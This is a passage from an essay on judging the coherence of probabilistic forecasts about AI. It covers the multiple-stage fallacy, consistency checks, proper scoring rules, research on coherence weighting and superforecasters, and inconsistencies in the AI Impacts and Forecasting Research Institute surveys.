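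Carlsmith's first premise raises the same problem. Someone who became certain that people could build such systems, and kept his other figures, would raise his 5 per cent estimate to about 8 per cent. But if they also learned that the systems had arrived decades early, they ought to change the later figures too, because there would be less time to make the systems safe.

Yudkowsky's example is weaker evidence against Silver's original forecast than it looks. The wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is more cautious and allows that a low probability in 2015 may have been reasonable. If Silver had kept his 50 per cent for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 74 per cent for the last two together, he would have got 4.6 per cent, which is about three times his figure but still low. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because by March traders knew more than that Trump had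 passed four stages. The article also notes that Trump won enough delegates, the people who vote at the party's convention, to avoid a fight there. So Silver's sixth stage turned out not to be needed.

Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) would work by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he added that he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before he started how high the answer must be for him to sign up. He defended the approach because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid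 the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

Kaufman argued in good faith, but he may still have got the conditional probabilities wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that freezing people and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, that would be a big surprise with some explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become popular and rich, which would also make somebody more likely to develop a way to revive people. It's very hard to imagine being that surprised and adjust thirty figures properly to match. However, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. That is one person's recollection, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

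Critics can also make the charge against pessimists. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and a doubter, Simplicia. Doomimir says that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems are too strong for people to correct, and that people can't get them all right the first time. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. With a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all 24 right is 29 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance overall requires about 99.6 per cent on each. She compares the argument with saying that no AI could ever draw pictures people like, because it would have to learn hands, birds, colours and so on separately. AI systems do draw such pictures, and those problems weren't separate.

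Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it. A reader of the dialogue gave a better reply. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, the reader said, and the errors come from treating optional steps as required and from not learning enough from the earlier steps. The reader's example was a team of developers. If the team keeps finding problems only after they occur and then fixing them, we should expect it to miss the next one too. If it has prevented every problem so far, we can be a bit more hopeful about the dangerous ones.

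So a long chain of steps is no reason to dismiss an estimate from either camp. For each step, a reader can ask whether the outcome could happen without it, and what someone would believe about the world after seeing all the earlier steps come true. Then they can write a chain for the opposite outcome, as Soares did, and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

### Questions that sort a pair of claims

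Two claims made in one camp may seem to exclude each other, for example that AI will seize power within weeks of overtaking people and that people will hand power to AI bit by bit over decades. A reader can ask four questions to find out whether the claims conflict and, if so, in what way.

1. **Did the same person make both claims?** If not, there is a contradiction only if someone has endorsed both.
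2. **Did they hold both at the same time?** An older claim is still part of their case if they rely on it, for instance by sending readers to the essay that contains it.
3. **Do the claims have the same scope?** They may cover different systems, dates or places. The sudden seizure might be about one secret laboratory and the gradual handover about the ordinary economy, and both could happen in the same world. "Power" may also mean control of weapons in one claim and of companies in the other.
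4. **Did the person assert the claims, or only entertain them?** Besides "might" and "if", the phrase "even if" is a sign that someone is only considering a possibility. Clarke's plea that the gallery owed Bacon a duty even if there was no contract didn't commit him to there being no contract.

A person contradicts themselves if they assert, at the same time and about the same thing, two claims that can't both be true. If they only considered the claims as possibilities, the claims are alternatives, and what remains is to check whether their probabilities are consistent. A reader can often do this without any numbers. Two claims that exclude each other can't both be more likely than not, so a writer who says "probably" about each has given them a combined probability above 1. If three claims exclude each other, at least one must have a probability of a third or less, and the writer should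 be able to say which.

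## Checking the probabilities against one another

People who forecast AI often give several probabilities, for different dates, harms or conditions. Some combinations of probabilities break the rules of probability, so a reader can find some mistakes by arithmetic, without knowing whether any single number is right. The previous section did this for premises that exclude each other. The table lists five more checks, each with an invented set of forecasts that fails it.

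| What to compare | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100, and a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't |
| Two deadlines | P(A by the earlier date) ≤ P(A by the later date) | A 50 per cent chance that AI can do any computer job by 2030, and a 30 per cent chance that it can by 2035 |
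| A combination and its parts | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B) | A 10 per cent chance that an AI system kills millions of people, and a 15 per cent chance that one escapes its developers' control and kills millions |
| Forecasts with and without a condition | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | A 30 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2040, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives and 1 per cent if it doesn't, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe overall |
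| Two wordings of one question | P(A) = P(A in other words) | Even odds by 2050 when someone asks for a year, and a 30 per cent chance by 2050 when someone asks for a probability |

All five apply only to credences that one person holds at one time, since people can change their minds.

The denial of a claim has to cover every other possibility. "AI will cause extinction" and "AI will make everyone rich" are not denials of each other, so someone who gives them 20 and 50 per cent has left 30 per cent for futures in which neither happens.

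The probability that AI reaches a given level by 2035 can't be lower than the probability that it does so by 2030, because anything achieved by 2030 has also been achieved by 2035. This rule doesn't apply to the probability that AI first reaches the level in a particular year, so a person can consistently give 10 per cent to 2030 and 5 per cent to 2035. Similarly, a disaster that kills at least a billion people can't be more likely than one that kills at least a million, because it also kills at least a million.

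People misjudge combinations of events because a detailed story can be easier to believe than a bare claim, although every added detail makes it less probable. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, note that psychologists have repeatedly found people, including experts, making this mistake. Their example is a judge named Chris who gives one event a probability of 0.95, another a probability of zero, and both together 0.6. Writers on AI often describe a takeover, or a successful escape from one, as a story with a laboratory, a year and a sequence of events. A reader can check that the forecaster gives the whole story no higher a probability than its ending.

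The probability that A and B are both true also can't be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. An optimist who is 90 per cent sure that AI will surpass people by 2060, and 80 per cent sure that nobody will know by then how to give it safe goals, has to give at least a 70 per cent chance to both being true. They may still expect safety for some other reason, but they can't call the combination unlikely.

The rule for conditions applies the previous section's formula for exclusive premises to a claim and its denial. In the table's example, the forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, but their other figures imply 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 12.7 per cent. A reader can often spot such a contradiction without the last figure, the chance of catastrophe if superhuman AI doesn't arrive. Here, a 30 per cent chance that it arrives and a 40 per cent chance that it then causes a catastrophe already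 give 12 per cent.

Two wordings are comparable only if they describe exactly the same event, and "catastrophe" and "extinction" may not. But someone who names 2050 as the year by which an event has even odds of happening should answer 50 per cent when asked how likely it is to happen by 2050.

### What incoherent numbers cost

To find out whether breaking these rules does any harm, we need a way of scoring forecasts. In the method Brier proposed in 1950, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between that number and their probability. A forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

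Under this method, people always expect their lowest penalty from reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule *proper*. For example, someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, if they say so, and 0.2425 if they say 65 per cent. Scoring by the plain difference, without squaring it, isn't proper. The same person would then expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60 per cent, 0.47 for saying 65 per cent, and 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

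In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty whatever happens. They also proved that no other set gets a lower total penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti had shown both results in 1974 for squared penalties, and the 2007 proof covers every continuous proper scoring rule.

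The forecaster in the table who gave 50 per cent for 2030 and 30 per cent for 2035 shows how this works. AI may reach the level by 2030 (in which case both events happen), after 2030 but by 2035, or not by 2035. The next table gives the total squared penalty in each case for this forecaster and two coherent rivals.

| When AI reaches the level | 50% by 2030, 30% by 2035 | 40% by 2030, 40% by 2035 | 2% by 2030, 2% by 2035 |
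|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| After 2030 but by 2035 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Not by 2035 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.001 |

The rival forecast of 40 per cent for both dates does better in every row. You can find this forecast, and be sure it will do better, without knowing anything about AI.

A drawing shows why, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. The horizontal axis is the probability that AI arrives by 2030, and the vertical axis is the probability that it arrives by 2035. The three possible outcomes are corners of a square: (1, 1) if AI arrives by 2030, (0, 1) if it arrives between the dates, and (0, 0) if it doesn't arrive by 2035. The coherent forecasts fill the triangle between these corners. A forecast's total penalty is the square of its distance from the corner for the actual outcome. The point (0.5, 0.3) lies outside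 the triangle, and the nearest point inside is (0.4, 0.4). Moving from a point outside a triangle to the nearest point in it brings you closer to all three corners, so (0.4, 0.4) gets a lower penalty than (0.5, 0.3) in every outcome.

The same result holds under a logarithmic rule, which is also proper and penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The incoherent forecaster scores 1.90, 1.90 or 1.05, and the rival who gives 40 per cent to both scores 1.83, 1.43 or 1.02.

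Philosophers have used the theorem to explain what is wrong with incoherence. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) summarises their argument that an incoherent set of credences is objectionable because some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out, a defect that coherent credences never have.

The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast will do better than the incoherent one, but the last column of the table shows that not every coherent forecast will. A person who gives 2 per cent for both dates passes every check, but if AI reaches the level by 2030, their penalty is more than twice the incoherent forecaster's.

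The guaranteed gain also depends on the size of the mistake. When the probabilities for two deadlines are in the wrong order, the gain is at least half the square of the gap between them. A gap of 20 percentage points guarantees a gain of at least 0.02, and a gap of 2 points at least 0.0002. Mistakes about rare events can therefore look smaller than they are. A person who gives a 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2050 and 1 per cent by 2100 loses almost nothing under squared penalties, but a government would probably treat those two figures very differently.

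### Whether coherent people are more accurate

The theorem compares a forecast with a version of the same forecast corrected to be coherent. It doesn't show whether people whose probabilities are coherent are more likely to be right than people whose probabilities aren't, so researchers have had to settle that with data.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues repaired forecasts from five panels of 17 to 47 people. The panelists were business students predicting share prices, students predicting economic indicators, basketball fans predicting two games, and Houston homeowners predicting local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which ten were simple and 24 were combinations, such as one share beating the market and another failing to. The researchers replaced each person's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. They also pooled the whole panel's probabilities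 and made the pool coherent.

| Average squared penalty | Each person's own forecasts | The same, made coherent | The panel's plain average | The panel's forecasts, pooled and made coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
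| Houston | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each person's forecasts coherent cut the penalty by between 9 and 19 per cent. The theorem guaranteed some improvement, so only its size is informative. The researchers therefore also used a measure that the theorem doesn't cover, the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. This difference rose in all five panels, for example from 6 to 11 percentage points for share prices.

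Making the forecasts coherent didn't make them good, though. Anyone who answers 50 per cent to every question gets a penalty of 0.25. The students who predicted share prices and the homeowners both had higher penalties than that, and their penalties were still slightly above 0.25 after the researchers made their numbers coherent. A follow-up, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008), extended the approach so that people could skip questions they felt unsure about.

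In the 1980s and 1990s, Wright and colleagues found no consistent link between how coherent people were and how accurate they were. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, think those studies had too few participants to detect one. The studies also averaged errors in a way that let opposite violations of coherence cancel out, so a person who made large mistakes in both directions could seem coherent.

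Later researchers looked for the link by giving coherent people more weight in a group forecast. They measure incoherence as the distance between a person's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. For the forecaster who said 50 and 30 per cent, this is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−β × distance), where β sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. With β = 10, the forecaster's weight is 0.24, while a perfectly coherent person's is 1. Suppose the only other member of the group is perfectly coherent and gives 20 per cent for 2030. The forecaster's repaired figure is 40 per cent, so the plain average is 30 per cent and the weighted average is 24 per cent.

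In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013), 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. For each topic they gave the probability that one statement was true, that it was false, that a rival statement was true, and that one or the other was true. Adjusting each student's probabilities to be consistent with one another, and giving more weight to students whose original answers were more consistent, improved accuracy by up to 30 per cent over a plain average.

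*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) tested both steps on forecasts and on events with known probabilities. Repairing the numbers improved accuracy every time. How much weighting helped depended on the formula and on how the researchers asked the questions. It helped more on the questions they had used to measure coherence than on unrelated ones, so coherence on one set of questions may not identify people who forecast well in general.

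### When coherence is a bad guide

Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 58 students, along with four experiments in which 2,858 people answered questions about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. They drew thousands of simulated panels of up to 100 people and compared different ways of weighting their members. In the best case, weighting cut the average error by 21.4 per cent on the general knowledge questions and by 38.0 per cent on the turtle questions.

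They think coherence went with accuracy for a different reason on each task. On the turtle questions, people could use Bayes' rule to calculate the right answers from the information they had, so anyone who reasoned coherently was bound to be accurate. On general knowledge, coherence was a sign that a person knew the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon gives Armstrong a probability of 1, Aldrin 0 and "one or the other" 1, which is coherent even if that person has never heard of the rules of probability.

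This explains the odd result that weighting worked better for the 30 students who saw the related statements far apart, with all the other topics in between, than for the 28 who saw them one after another. It is harder to be coherent when you can't remember what you said 60 questions ago, so the students in the first group who managed it were mostly those who knew about the moon landing. In the second group, even students who knew nothing about it could make their numbers add up.

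If the same is true of AI forecasts, probabilities that add up in a single table are weak evidence about the forecaster, because anyone can check a table before publishing it. Numbers that agree across separate interviews and essays are somewhat better evidence, though they may agree only because the forecaster memorised one figure and repeats it. The same may not be true of AI forecasts, however, because some people know the answers to general knowledge questions, and nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

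Weighting people by coherence gave too much weight to two kinds of people. The first kind answers 50 per cent to everything. Four participants in the turtle experiments did this, which made them coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With the harshest weighting, some panels of 100 did slightly worse than panels of 25, because a larger panel was more likely to include one of these people, who then got too much weight. Karvetski and colleagues had already run into this problem. They got better results by ignoring whether a person's probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to 1, since people who don't know tend to say 50 per cent to both. The second kind is confident but mistaken. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was first on the moon is as coherent as someone who is certain that Armstrong was.

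In debates about AI, someone with no idea whether AI will end in disaster may say "fifty-fifty" and pass the check on denials. A pessimist or optimist who is completely certain and wrong will also pass it.

The 21.4 per cent figure should also be discounted, because Collins and colleagues scored people by the absolute difference between their probability and the truth, the improper rule that rewards people for overstating their confidence. They found that harsh weighting tended to favour answers that were both coherent and certain, and such answers do especially well under this rule when they are right. The gain of up to 30 per cent in the 2013 study was measured with squared penalties, so the benefit doesn't depend on the scoring rule, but its size may.

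### Superforecasters

From 2011, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events, such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the organisers of one group of entrants named its most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) asked whether superforecasters were also more coherent. They gave two online surveys to superforecasters, to less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and to students at the University of Pennsylvania. The second survey included five problems that require Bayes' rule, and 67 superforecasters, 90 less accurate forecasters and 186 students answered it.

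In one problem, 1,000 Americans take an HIV test. All ten people who have the virus test positive, and so do 40 who don't. Participants had to give the probability that a new person with a positive result has HIV, which is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. An answer within one percentage point counted as correct.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
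| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Which jar a biscuit came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer screening | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did better on all five problems, but most of them got three of the five wrong. Those who got a problem wrong were about as far from the answer as everyone else who did. So more superforecasters knew the rule or thought to apply it, but the rest showed no sign of a better feel for the numbers.

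The first survey, with 173 superforecasters, gave less clear results. Superforecasters more often chose the more informative of two medical tests (77 per cent did, against 63 per cent of regular forecasters and 54 per cent of students). The three groups did not differ reliably on another task, which was to pick the information that would help them identify an enemy.

Mellers and colleagues concluded that good judgement may be more of a single skill than researchers had thought. The evidence is modest, since the correlations between a person's scores for coherence and for other kinds of good judgement ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. The groups also differed in more than accuracy, because superforecasters worked in teams and some had studied probability, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in it. Textbook problems about test results measure whether people can use Bayes'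 rule when given the figures, which is easier than keeping their own forecasts consistent.

Newer research measures coherence more directly. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, developed a questionnaire that tests whether people apply the rules for denials, combinations and the like. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher made more accurate forecasts, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure the researchers collected. Ho and Budescu (2020) had reported a correlation of −0.41 between scores on an earlier version and the squared penalties of 243 people on a public forecasting site, where lower penalties are better. That accounts for about 17 per cent of the differences in accuracy, which is a lot for a short questionnaire.

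*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also found that people who reason well with Bayes' rule and pay attention to how common things are forecast more accurately, even after allowing for general intelligence. The link may hold for machines too, since FutureSearch reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy among nine AI forecasters.

These tournaments asked questions that would be settled within months or a few years, so forecasters learned how they had done and could improve. We don't know whether coherence is as good a guide to the accuracy of forecasts about 2070, because nobody can score those yet.

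### What to do with a violation

A reader who finds numbers that don't fit should first ask how large the gap is. Collins and colleagues ignored gaps of up to 0.01 in the turtle experiments, because people could enter only rounded answers. Forecasts about AI are rougher. Someone who gives three exclusive possibilities a third each and writes "33 per cent" three times gets a total of 99 per cent because of rounding, and a person who answers in tens can easily be 10 points out.

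Larger gaps may come from inattention. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in how to set out such problems, and their probabilities became more coherent immediately afterwards. If a short lesson can fix a fault, the fault is weak evidence about how well a person understands the world or whether they wanted a particular answer. But carelessness alone wouldn't often produce mistakes that all favour one side, as when an optimist rounds every danger down or a pessimist forgets each time to subtract the safe futures.

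Passing the checks is no evidence that a forecast is right. By the theorem, given any two different coherent forecasts, each scores better than the other in some possible outcome, so we can't use arithmetic to choose between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 69. Accuracy can also improve while the numbers remain inconsistent, so *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), a study of AI systems that sort items into categories, recommends reporting accuracy and consistency separately.

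Finally, a person can repair the numbers and leave the reasoning as it was. The forecaster who gave a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, when their other figures implied 12.7, has at least three ways out:

- accept 12.7 per cent;
- keep the 5 per cent and lower the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 from 30 to about 10 per cent;
- keep the 5 per cent and lower the chance of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, from 40 to about 14 per cent.

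Each repair is coherent, but each requires the forecaster to believe something different. Lowering the chance of superhuman AI means expecting slower progress, so the forecaster must also revise whatever they wrote about rapid progress. Lowering the chance of catastrophe means trusting the people who build AI more. Someone who wants to keep the 5 per cent can change whichever figure is easiest to give up, and the numbers will still be consistent. Using the nearest coherent numbers, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this problem. A person who moves from 50 and 30 per cent to 40 and 40 will get a lower penalty, but if the 50 came from an argument that progress is accelerating and the 30 from an argument that it will stall, neither argument supports 40. It is more useful to ask which of the original numbers the person now thinks was wrong, and what persuaded them.

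## How coherent forecasts about AI have been

Most published forecasts about AI are medians or averages from groups of people, and a group can look incoherent even when each member is coherent. Survey researchers partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. The people who get each version should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the question.

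### Every task and every job

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. It asks them about two almost identical events: when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, respondents are asked to judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

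The researchers answered the other way round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap in the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found it again in the next two. The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
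| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The fourth survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, still described its results as "coming soon".

As *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* notes, each researcher was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves on paper. The random assignment lets us estimate how far apart their answers would have been. In 2023, the people asked about tasks gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, while those asked about jobs gave only a 20 per cent chance by 2051, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If everyone had answered both questions in the same way, the average person's probability for jobs would have been at least 30 points too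 low to be consistent with their probability for tasks. Some of them would surely have noticed and changed one of the answers.

Disagreement among researchers can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs, because both groups contained the same mix of opinions. The method of combining the answers can't explain it either, because the gap also appears in Adamczewski's tables of raw answers. There, the median person who named a date for a 50 per cent chance said 20 years for tasks and 70 for jobs. Fatigue is also a poor explanation, because the survey took about 15 minutes and 95 per cent of the people who answered anything reached the end. Tired people might answer carelessly, but carelessness wouldn't push the date for jobs decades later in three consecutive surveys.

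Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a war or a ban on AI research could therefore consistently give a later date for jobs. But this would explain the 2023 answers only if researchers thought a major disruption before 2047 was at least 60 per cent likely. If they thought it less likely, a 50 per cent chance for tasks would imply more than a 20 per cent chance for jobs. It's hard to believe that so many people who work on AI think disruption is that likely.

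Two explanations remain. The people who considered jobs first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task". They may also have read the definitions differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues said that testing the questions had suggested two possible misreadings. People may include physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks, and they may take "automating a job" to mean that companies have actually done it, although the question says otherwise. AI Impacts could tell these explanations apart by not asking a random half of the respondents about particular jobs.

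Adamczewski's analysis gives some support to the idea that respondents read the questions differently. When he plotted the probabilities that individuals gave to full automation of jobs by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The answers about tasks did not split as sharply. The two clusters may be people who understood the question differently, or people who understood it the same way but expect very different outcomes this century. Either way, a median that falls between the clusters is far from most people's answers.

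Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third way. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 years forecast for every job. But each projection covers only one area and assumes that progress won't speed up.

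### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. Adamczewski reports these median answers from 2023.

| | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
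| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the people who named years put even odds 20 years away. The people who gave probabilities put the chance at 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which put even odds 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

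Both halves of the respondents read the same definition of the same event, which rules out vague definitions and differences of opinion here. The remaining explanation is the form of the answer. Someone with only a rough idea of the future may be influenced by the numbers on the page, and the two forms showed different numbers. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

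Some of the related answers are consistent with each other. The median respondent to the survey gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80 per cent chance within 30 years. Respondents also gave about even odds to an argument that progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The three probabilities rise with the length of the period, as they should.

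Where the answers clash, a writer can choose the one that suits a preferred conclusion. From this survey, a writer could report that researchers see a 90 per cent chance of machines beating people at every task within 50 years, or a 10 per cent chance of their doing so at every job. Adamczewski found that people had reported the results for tasks far more widely than those for jobs, which favours short timelines. He suggests publishing one combined curve, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This would make selective quotation harder, but a researcher's argument for 2047 or 2116 doesn't support 2073.

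### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording was in forecasts of extinction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast many related events and tried to persuade one another in several rounds of discussion. The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, and showed them ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

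| Median forecast for 2100 | Human extinction from any cause | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Every row passes the check on combinations and their parts, because no row gives AI a higher probability than all causes together. The graduates also kept the ratio between the two nearly the same in both formats. But 2 per cent is 1 in 50, which is 600,000 times as likely as 1 in 30 million. A reader who saw only one of the last two rows would have no reason to suspect an inconsistency.

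The same group of people estimated the risk of the same event both times, and they can't plausibly have learned something between the two surveys that cut the risk so drastically. The format must be responsible, but it changed in two ways at once. Everyday percentages mostly lie between about 5 and 95, so a person who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1 or 2 per cent without meaning 1 in 100 or 1 in 50. In the other format, a list of examples that included lightning strikes and future presidents may have drawn people towards tiny numbers. To separate these effects, the institute would have to give the same examples in both formats. It may also be that most of the graduates had no settled probability in mind.

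The experiment covered members of the public, not the tournament's participants. The participants' answers probably depend less on whether they are asked for percentages or odds, because many experts had thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if switching to odds reduced superforecasters' estimates by a factor only a thousandth as large as the public's, their 0.38 per cent would still fall to about 1 in 160,000. The same doubt applies to the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, their four versions of a question about extinction, or something as bad, all had medians of 5 or 10 per cent, so the answer doesn't depend much on how the question describes the disaster. But this doesn't show whether people who say 5 per cent would also say 1 in 20 if asked for odds.

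### How the tournament's first forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models, and the last covers a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

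| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and experts didn't underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate and much more accurate than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

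Accuracy on early questions did not show whose view of the distant future to trust, although the institute had hoped it would. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly found, in a different survey, that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

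The tournament participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is coherent if they expect the danger to appear only once AI passes some threshold. We would also expect this pattern if people feel freer to follow their preferred conclusion when nobody can check it soon, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the forecasts alone. Coherence also requires that superforecasters whose low estimates of the danger depended on slow progress raised them when progress turned out fast, unless other evidence pushed them back down. The tournament's next large batch of questions, including one on whether AI with general human abilities will exist, is due to be resolved in 2030.

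### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public every month. Because members answer repeatedly, researchers can compare one person's forecasts across months, which the AI Impacts surveys don't allow.

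One of the panel's first results showed how easily a reader can mistake a predicted share of opinion for a probability. Members read descriptions of how AI might look in 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, say that each description fitted best. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert's estimates were 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow progress, which the institute first reported as the chances of each.

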